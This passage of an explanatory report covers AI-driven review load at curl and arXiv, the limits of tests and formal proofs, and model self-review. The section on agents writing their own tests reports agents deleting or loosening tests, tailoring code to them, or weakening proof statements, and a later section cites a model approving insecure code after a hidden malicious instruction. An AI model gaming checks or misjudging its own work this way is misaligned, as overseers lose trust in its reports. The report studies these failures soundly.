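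In May 2025, the curl project began asking reporters whether they had used AI and banning anyone who sent "AI slop" (worthless AI-generated text). Willison quotes Stenberg as saying at the time that curl had not yet received a single valid report made with AI help. According to Open Source Security's *curl vs ai with daniel stenberg* (2025), reporters could use AI if they disclosed it and made sure the report was accurate. Slop kept arriving, and by July it made up about 20% of submissions. Stenberg suspected that many of the other poor reports were also AI-written.

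People who knew how to use AI were already producing good reports with it as well. That autumn, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of them found with an AI code analyser, and the team made about 50 fixes as a result. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports on a talk in which Stenberg described both experiences.

The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg hoped that without the money, fewer people would send reports they hadn't checked, and submissions dropped substantially in February. From March, they rose to about twice the 2025 rate, but the slop had almost disappeared. When someone asked what curl had done, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

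He is probably right that better AI was the main cause. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. But the end of the bounty may also have put off people who were only after money. Since it came just before the improvement, curl's figures can't separate the two effects.

Better reports made the workload heavier because a real report needs a fix and an advisory, while a false one only has to be disproved. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes spending almost all his days on them, working longer hours than ever before and worrying about his teammates.

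The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. The maintainers rested and returned to work they had neglected, and Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency occurred, but the flaws remained in the code. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced an early October release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them only the third rated high-severity since 2021.

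Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. This policy covers more than 90% of submissions. Public reporting may spread the work, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Stenberg accepts that risk because the flaws are minor.

In the latest test, in November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and the remaining one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. The team had also begun to apply a stricter standard for calling something a vulnerability,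 which lowers the 11% figure.

A screen designed to remove nonsense is much less useful now. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's reports described ordinary bugs, so nearly 60% were useful once vulnerabilities are included. At that rate, the 10-minute screen in the example would pass 54 of 60 useful reports and 8 of 40 useless ones. The team would need 141 hours, up from 71 in the original example, and would lose six useful reports instead of one. Curl now needs to sort reports mainly by importance, so a maintainer labels each new report for assessment, and the team then decides whether it is a vulnerability and how serious it is.

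### Disclosure, vetting and size limits

Rahman and colleagues cite a survey of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, which found that 118 had a policy on AI use. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required disclosure and 74% required human involvement. Disclosure can prompt a reviewer to ask more questions, but it depends on honesty and becomes less informative as AI use spreads. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that, by autumn 2026, all of the hundreds of reports curl had recently received involved AI.

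Vetting contributors works badly when people can easily create new identities. HackerOne, the website curl uses for security reports, lowers the reputation of people who send invalid reports, but they can open another account. Stenberg would like to require a minimum account age and limit how often each person can submit. When asked what makes a newcomer's AI-written change credible, 82% of practitioners in the survey rated a professional response to feedback as highly influential and 81% rated evidence of testing that way, but only 23% did so for an active GitHub profile. Agents also respond politely to feedback, so that signal may become less reliable.

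Size limits are easy to apply, and size predicts effort fairly well within known projects. Dao and colleagues suggest flagging changes that add more than 500 lines. They acknowledge that this penalises large changes a project needs, and propose exempting work linked to an issue on the project's list.

A fee, perhaps refundable for good reports, would make senders bear some of the cost directly. Stenberg decided against one because handling international payments and complaints would create more work, and a fee would put off some people with real findings.

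### A cap on scientific papers

arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that researchers share before peer review), has tried limiting volume directly. Its moderators are volunteers who decide whether a paper is suitable for the site. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The latest month's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

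From 1 October 2026, arXiv limits each person to submitting two papers a month. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to need a limit, and moderators dealt with those few individually.

Submissions rose anyway, to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. There is no sign yet that the cap has had a large effect, though one month of data can't show what would have happened without it.

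One likely reason is that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. telescoper (2026), an astronomy and science blog, predicted that large collaborations would get round it by having members take turns submitting. The cap also doesn't limit growth in the number of submitters. It may improve quality slightly if prolific authors drop their weakest papers first, but moderators still have to check everything that arrives.

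arXiv has other gates that target particular kinds of paper. Computer science reviews and position papers must pass peer review elsewhere first, because arXiv can't afford to check their quality in depth, as The Decoder explains. This saves its moderators time but passes the work to other reviewers. Authors also risk a year's suspension if they submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, according to CERN Courier (2026). A moderator can confirm a made-up reference quickly and with little risk of punishing a careful author, although a paper with real references can still be worthless.

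### Newcomers and sound AI-assisted work

All these filters can shut out people with something useful to offer. According to research that Rahman and colleagues cite, casual contributors are about half of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but make fewer than 2% of the commits. A project that turns them away loses little code at first, but it may lose future maintainers. Another study they cite, covering 294 repositories, found that projects merged one-time contributors' work 18% less often than the researchers estimated they otherwise would have. Stricter filters or poorer submissions could explain the difference.

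Reviewers may also treat identical work differently depending on whether they think a person or an AI produced it. The survey asked practitioners about a change that passes its tests and claims to reorganise code without altering what it does. 52% said they would probably accept it without further explanation if a person had written it, but only 20% if an AI had. Rahman and colleagues caution that the wording and order of the questions probably exaggerated this difference. Reviewers usually have to guess how someone produced a change, so a newcomer who wrote the code and used AI only to polish the description may face the same suspicion.

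Reviewers who are suspicious of a newcomer's change may withhold help as well as approval. Some respondents said they no longer write long, educational comments on changes that look like unedited AI output. Beginners who rely on AI may need those explanations most, but a reviewer has little reason to teach someone who will only paste the comment into a chatbot.

Most respondents didn't want to exclude newcomers. When they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI-written work without putting much effort into it, 56% would ask the person to show that they understood it, and 38% would want them to discuss the problem with the project first. Only 13% would close the submission for looking like unedited AI output. In practice, reviewers may be less patient when they are overloaded.

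Rahman and colleagues argue that stricter treatment is fair if the reviewer explains what is missing and lets the contributor try again. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* does part of this by requiring the security team to explain each rejection. This approach seems good for newcomers willing to do the work, if the reviewer can explain the problem briefly. Writing a detailed letter for every rejection would use up much of the time that triage saves.

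Caps are harder to defend on these grounds, because authors can't exceed them whatever evidence they provide. Avasthi (2026), a researcher, objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to its moderators' spare time. She argues that work sped up by AI is still human science, since people choose the questions and judge the results. She also notes that rejected papers count towards the limit. arXiv says it has to protect its volunteers while it finds something better. That justifies a temporary limit, but the case weakens if submissions keep rising and moderators get little relief.

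Stenberg rejects ignoring all AI-made reports, because users would stay vulnerable to the real flaws they describe. Such a rule would have excluded every report curl received in recent months. He asks people to begin their reports with a short paragraph in their own words, so the team can understand the problem before reading hundreds of lines of AI-written text.

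## Tests and formal proofs in place of reading

Automated checks can reject faulty work without taking up any reviewer's time, as curl's 200 automated jobs do for proposed changes. A coding agent can also run the checks itself and use the error messages to revise its work until everything passes, so a person sees only the version that passed.

Catching faults with tests saves rounds of review. In the earlier example, reviewers sent changes back in a quarter of reviews, so 6 new changes a day led to 8 reviews. If tests caught enough faults to lower that share to 15%, there would be 7.1 reviews a day (6/0.85). But someone still has to read every change at least once, unless the checks cover everything a reviewer would look for.

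### What each kind of check can establish

The web shop whose address form rejected the name O'Brien shows what the common checks cover. One is a linter, a program that scans code for suspicious or untidy patterns without running it.

| Check | What a pass establishes | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | Each part of the program receives the kind of data it expects, such as text | The form saves the wrong address |
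| Linter | The code contains none of the listed patterns | Tidy code that does the wrong thing |
| Ordinary test | The program gives the expected result for the chosen inputs | O'Brien works but D'Angelo-Smith doesn't |
| Property test | A rule, such as "the saved name matches the typed name", holds for many generated inputs | An input that the generator didn't produce |
| Formal proof | A precise statement holds for every input it covers | Anything the statement leaves out |

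Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, recommends several kinds of checks, each for a different purpose. One is mutation testing, which checks the tests themselves by making small deliberate changes to the code and rerunning them. If the tool removes the apostrophe fix and the tests still pass, they don't test the fix.

All these checks have trouble catching violations of unwritten rules. If a shop's software lets a customer use the same voucher twice, the program runs normally but the shop loses money. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

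A project also has to act on what its tools find. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of agents' pull requests for reorganising code. Many of these added new linter warnings, often while removing old ones, and some added security scanner warnings that nobody visibly discussed.

### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

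In a study published in March 2026, METR measured how much tests miss. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An automated grader counts a problem as solved if the agent's change passes tests that come from the original human fix and that the agent can't see.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest). They judged 296 AI-written pull requests without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. For each, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, and gave their main reason.

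Since maintainers are inconsistent, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' overall scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' decisions than on test results, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

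Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had been too weak. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour can't detect. The mix depended on the model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to do the job.
- Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on many problems that its predecessor had failed, but with code that maintainers rejected for its quality.
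- Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models did.

METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which each model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
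| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The exact times are unreliable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length. METR is confident only that tests greatly overstate what the models can do.

The agents had a single attempt, whereas a developer would normally revise a change after feedback. But many of the rejected changes needed more than minor tidying. Even when METR counted every change that maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable, scores were only about half those based on the tests. Some maintainers may also have recognised their projects' old fixes, which would raise the 68% baseline and make the AI changes look worse by comparison. But METR told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the AI changes look better.

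The newest of the five models dates from September 2025, and later ones may write more acceptable code. METR's data don't show clearly whether the gap is closing. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance, but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only the best models of their time.

Suppose agents submit 100 changes, 60 pass the tests and half of those are acceptable. If the tests reject no good changes, they catch 40 of the 70 unacceptable ones (57%), and nobody has to read those 40. In METR's data, tests appear to reject few good changes. Maintainers looked at failed attempts on 27 problems and found a valid solution for only one. But a team that merged all 60 passing changes would accept 30 bad ones.

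People also reject changes for reasons unrelated to the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected agent-written pull requests by cause, and only 17% had failed automated builds or tests. Another 31% had problems with the pull request as a whole, such as duplicating other work, being too large to review or adding a feature nobody wanted. Tests can't detect that a project doesn't want a feature. But the 17% understates how useful tests are, because it excludes the faults that agents fixed before anyone rejected the change.

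### Proofs that nobody has to read

A formal proof can establish a result by logic for every possible input, even when there are too many to test. An input of just eight bytes has about 18 quintillion possible values, and a computer running a million tests a second would need more than 500,000 years to try them all.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program, the proof checker, checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow from its rules. For example, if the proof has already established A, and also that A implies B, the checker accepts B. The proof can therefore come from an unreliable source. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review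 the code, because the checker would reject any invalid proof and the agent would have to try again.

The largest demonstration came from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. At five seconds a line, reading it would take one person about 12 working years. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

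Dozens of people had compiled the code by then, and several proof checkers had accepted it. One of these checkers got through the full proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Using independently written checkers helps because any checker can have bugs, and a false proof would have to get past all of them. Lean itself has had a bug that affected the soundness of its proofs. Two of the checkers have also been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

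### Whether the statement says what was meant

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

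If a mistake in translating a statement into formal language makes it false, trying to prove it will expose the error. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is much more dangerous. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave an AI tool the deliberately wrong step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). When the tool translated the step into Lean, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

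Such errors seem to be common when AI writes the statements. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. They work for a formal verification company, so they have an interest in stressing how hard specification is, but these figures come from other researchers.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and experts had vetted it. Other results need far more reading. Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, announced in October 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition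 would presumably have made the theorem false.

Readers can also mistake which result has been proved. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Although OpenAI never said it did, someone who saw only that the code had passed the checker could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

### What Claude proved about 123 software libraries

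In software, people usually have to start from scratch when they write the statement to be proved, which has traditionally made proofs very laborious. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, spent years on theirs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that avoided much of this work by starting from existing tests.

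The 123 open-source libraries in the project already had fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal statement, and Claude wrote the proof. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof guarantees that the test program exits normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

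Anthropic's AI-assisted formal verification of existing software took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. It also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, because the proof can't be completed while the program can still crash. Claude prepared fixes for these bugs.

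The proved property is still narrow, since a library that unpacks a file into the wrong contents satisfies it as long as nothing crashes. The proofs cover only the 239 entry points where the fuzz tests call the libraries, so other ways of using the same code may still have bugs. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what may be the first published proof to cover a complete Linux program on x86.

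The software that proved code runs on can also have faults. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a memory bug in the Lean runtime, which the verified program needs to run.

Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its format. This rules out more faults than the absence of crashes does. The proof was practical because someone had already written the standard, but most business software has no such document.

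### Reviewing the specification instead of the work

If a check is strong enough, people can read the specification (the tests or formal statements that define what the work must do) instead of the work itself. This saves time only if the specification is easier to check than the work. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is tiny compared with its 17 million lines of proof, but a full formal specification for a ten-line code change could easily be longer than the change.

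The saving is much larger when one specification covers many outputs. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* argues that for some kinds of task, such as translating code between languages, people can specify correctness once and apply that specification to every case. Suppose the specification takes 100 hours to write and check, and reading each output would take 2 hours. Then the specification saves time once there are more than 50 outputs, and it saves 1,900 hours over 1,000 outputs. A specification that programs must not crash can be reused in the same way, but a new feature usually needs its own because someone has to decide what that feature should do.

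An error in a shared specification is also worse than an error in one output, because it affects every output. Reviewers may overlook it for the same reasons they overlook faults in code, especially if the specification is long and has seemed fine for months. They should therefore use some of the time saved to read specifications more slowly than they read ordinary changes.

People also have to check that the formal model matches the real program. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude to model part of etcd, a database, it returned essentially the textbook version of etcd's algorithm. The model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. One remedy that takes little effort is to run the program and the model on the same inputs and compare the results. Anthropic's project did something similar with an interpreter for a subset of Python. OpenNET reports that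 this interpreter agreed with the standard one on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and that the rest were known edge cases.

Osmani expects people to shift their attention towards intent, taste and architecture, and to step in when an automated check breaks. He warns that the checks can also run out of capacity. A team must then add capacity, slow its agents down or accept lower quality, as it must when human reviewers are overloaded. However, adding computers is usually easier than adding experienced reviewers.

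### Agents that write or change their own tests

An agent that fails a test can fix its code, but it can also delete the test, loosen it or write code that recognises the test's input. Tolmach and Klaus describe the same risk with proofs, where an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it is meant to prove.

An agent's tests can miss its mistakes even when it isn't trying to cheat. Suppose it wrongly decides that the web shop's form should remove apostrophes. Its code turns O'Brien into OBrien, its test checks for OBrien, and the test passes. Mutation testing wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the test does check the code's behavior. Someone who knows what the form should do has to read the test or write it.

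The usual safeguard is to keep acceptance tests where the agent can't edit them. A team can also hide some of these tests so the agent can't tailor its code to them. Hidden tests give the agent less feedback, so it also needs visible ones. If it retries many times after failing the hidden tests, it may fit its code to those too.

The checks on the Riemann proof followed the same principle. The Lean community put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the proof established exactly that statement. Sutherland's log shows that the Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had changed a definition. It also shows that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a proof that assumes its conclusion. The final checks ran on an exported copy of the proof that couldn't execute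 code.

Locking the tests prevents tampering but doesn't make them complete. The agents in METR's study couldn't see or change the grader's tests, but maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

Software teams can't lock every test permanently either, because the required behaviour changes. The web shop may have an old test that checks that the form rejects apostrophes, and the agent must change that test so that the form can accept O'Brien's name. A team can let agents add tests freely but require a person to approve any change to an existing one, even if the team merges other code automatically. The reviewer then only has to decide whether the shop had a good reason for rejecting apostrophes.

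## When a model reviews its own work

Tests miss many faults, and teams often ask the agent that wrote the code to look for these faults before a person does. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those agents had written, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies see review as their main problem.

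Self-review mostly seems to supplement human review, since 82% of respondents said developers still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. Only 22% said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, so most organisations would struggle to tell whether self-review helps.

### What the reviewing copy sees

A self-reviewer has the same training as the author but doesn't always have the same information:

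| Form of self-review | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Second look in the same conversation | The request, the output and the steps that led to it |
| Fresh copy of the model | The output, sometimes with the request |
| Several attempts compared | Several separate outputs for the same request |
| Loop of writing and grading | The grader sees the output and the marking criteria, and the writer then sees the grader's comments |

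Suppose the web shop's agent reviews its code that turned O'Brien into OBrien. If it does so in the same conversation, it rereads its reasoning for removing the apostrophe and may find it convincing again. A fresh copy that sees only the code finds a tidy function that strips apostrophes and can't know that the shop wanted to keep them. It is more likely to notice the mistake if it also sees the customer's complaint.

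Comparing attempts exposes a wrongly removed apostrophe if most of them keep it. If the request is ambiguous and every attempt removes it, their agreement makes the mistake look correct. A grader in a loop can also miss the mistake if its marking criteria don't mention apostrophes.

### When a second look makes the work better

A second look can repair faulty work, but it can also spoil work that was right. If a share p of outputs is right, the reviewer spoils a share f of those, detects a share d of the wrong ones and repairs a share r of the ones it detects, then the share that is right afterwards is

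p(1 − f) + (1 − p)dr

Suppose 80% of outputs are correct, and the reviewer detects 40% of the wrong ones and fixes 70% of the ones it detects. If it also makes 5% of the correct outputs wrong, the share of correct outputs rises to 81.6%. If it makes 10% of them wrong, the share falls to 77.6%.

Self-review therefore helps only if f is below (1 − p)dr/p, which is 7% in this example. The limit gets much stricter as the agent improves, because there are fewer faults to repair and more good work to spoil:

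| Right before review | Highest spoiling rate at which review still helps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 95% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured these rates for 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Each model answered a question and then reconsidered its answer without any new information. Two of the results show how much the starting accuracy matters:

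| | Llama-3.1-8B on school maths | Llama-3.1-70B on reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right afterwards | 43.0% | 88.2% |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed a far larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points because it had so few right answers to begin with. The larger model's accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Across the study, reconsidering lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the reading questions and in 10 of 28 on school maths.

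The wording of the instruction also matters. When Zhang tried five wordings with 11 models on the reading questions, all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and wordings that pushed the model to change its answer caused more errors than they corrected.

One remedy is to revise only the answers that look doubtful. For one model, reconsidering every answer to reading questions lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but letting a trained classifier choose which ones to revise raised it to 86.0%. The same approach failed for another model on questions about cause and effect. Revising every answer would have raised its accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but accuracy stayed at 56.1% when the classifier chose. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

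### Why early reports of self-correction were too optimistic

Several papers from 2023 reported that language models could improve their reasoning by criticising it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that much of this improvement came from how the experiments were set up.

Some experiments had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model couldn't make a right answer wrong because it never revised one, so f was zero. With this help, GPT-4's score on school maths problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself, its score fell to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice common-sense questions, where several wrong options look plausible on a second reading.

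GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions, so its four-point fall in the first round is a difference of eight answers. But scores also fell for the other models in the study, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2.

Other experiments had started from poor instructions. In one, the model had to write text using a given list of words, and the request for feedback explained the task better than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved the explanation into the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. A team that sees large gains from self-review should check whether a clearer request would produce the same gains at lower cost.

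They also compared debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers, with voting, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. With nine responses each, voting scored 88.2% on school maths and debate 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single response. Much of the benefit of debate seems to have come from the extra attempts. Voting works well when the answer is a number, but two correct code changes rarely match word for word, so comparing them requires running or judging them.

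### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't apply knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response.

Tsui calls the difference a blind spot, measured as the percentage by which a model's success rate is lower when the error is in its own text than when it is in the user's. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in a user's text would recover from about 28% of those in its own. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4%.

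Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without further training, which shows that the models already had the knowledge to correct themselves in these cases. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which mostly show finished answers and almost never show someone noticing a mistake and correcting it. Training data produced by reasoning models contains many such corrections, so today's agents may be less prone to it.

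However, Tsui had planted these errors. When models reviewed their own real mistakes, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Presenting the work as someone else's helps a model catch errors it can recognise, but those may be a small part of the errors it makes.

### Leniency towards the model's own actions

Agents judge actions as well as answers, for example when deciding whether a change is safe to merge. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions in three settings: in the response that produced them, in the next response of the same conversation, and in a new conversation where a user presented them.

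When reviewing in a new conversation, models rated a correct code change higher than a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they reviewed the code in the response after the one in which they wrote it, and to 89% when they wrote and reviewed it in the same response. They mainly overrated the faulty changes. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code that it had written after reading a malicious instruction hidden in the project.

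Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on how leniently it reviewed it. The model was more lenient when the code appeared in the conversation as its own earlier response, and most lenient when it had actually written that code. A developer who tests a self-reviewer on a fixed set of examples from elsewhere will therefore overestimate how well it works in practice. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the leniency, but moving the review to a new conversation mostly did.

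Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so it isn't clear how large the effect is in long agent sessions. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. Asking the agents to look for bugs gave more realistic estimates than asking whether the work was right.

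Reviewing in a fresh conversation removes a source of bias, but the reviewer doesn't necessarily find more faults. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reported that a model found more planted errors in a fresh conversation than when it took a second look in the same one. Song then audited the records in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) and excluded one batch of reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Without that batch, the F1 score was 28.6% for the fresh-conversation reviewer and 27.1% for the same-conversation reviewer, which is not a significant difference.

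The fresh copy was also at a disadvantage in the test because it didn't see the original request. Even two fresh reviews together found only 42.7% of the 150 planted errors. A new conversation is still the better default, since it is easy to start and can include the request, but the gain may be small.

### Training a model to grade its own proofs

Self-review can work well when a model has learned to do it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was trained to review its own proofs. Before this training, a model that wrote and graded a proof in the same response tended to call it correct even when a separate grader could easily find flaws.

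The researchers first trained that separate grader on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. A grader rewarded only for the right score could invent flaws to justify a low one, so they trained another model to check that the flaws it reported were real. They then trained the proof writer to grade its own work, with about three quarters of the reward depending on the proof and a quarter on how accurately it graded itself. The writer did best by producing a correct proof, but when a proof was flawed, it earned more reward by reporting the flaw than by hiding it.

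For the hardest problems, a single model then wrote and graded in a loop:

1. It wrote 64 proofs and produced 64 reviews of each.
2. It took the highest-scoring proofs and revised each one in response to several of its reviews.
3. It repeated this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 reviews.

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the score doesn't depend on the model's own grading.

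Repeated review helps when each review has some chance of finding the flaw. If that chance is 10% and the reviews are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is about 0.1% (0.9^64). But if the model can't recognise the flaw at all, 64 reviews are no better than one. The method also requires a lot of computing, with 4,096 reviews in the first round alone.

Proofs suit this approach unusually well because a reader can find every flaw in the text itself. But a code change can be logically sound and still break a rule that isn't written in the code.

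### Current coding agents reviewing their own code

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They collected 109 faulty pieces of code from each model and paired each with a correct version by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all the code in a fresh environment. They could write and run tests but didn't know which model had written the code. The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

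Several were even more likely to accept faulty code if they had written it themselves:

| Reviewer | Own faulty code accepted | Other models' faulty code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT models | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

The other four models showed no clear difference. The GPT models also accepted more of their own correct code, so they were more lenient towards their own work in general and not better at judging it.

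Each review ran in a fresh environment with no author named, so the conversation can't explain this leniency. A likely reason is that a copy of the same model makes the same wrong assumption about what the code should do. Different models can also share errors, but they seem to do so less often here.

These results look far worse than the 99% that Khullar and colleagues measured in new conversations, probably because the faults were different. Khullar's models wrote each change in one go, whereas the agents in the Amazon study had run and tested their code before submitting it. Agents correct many mistakes as they work, so the mistakes left at the end are the ones they are worst at seeing. The Amazon results are closer to what a company would get by adding self-review to a modern agent.

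Giving an accept-or-reject verdict may also be harder than pointing out possible problems. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best review agent's top five comments mentioned 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging.

Agents could complete more work if they were better at judging their own attempts. In the Amazon benchmark, agents worked through series of 20 requests, each building on the last. On average, a single attempt completed 51% of the series, but at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 71%. An agent that made eight attempts and could pick out the best would gain about 20 percentage points. But when the models reviewed a faulty version and its correct counterpart separately, they judged both correctly in only 4% to 19% of pairs.

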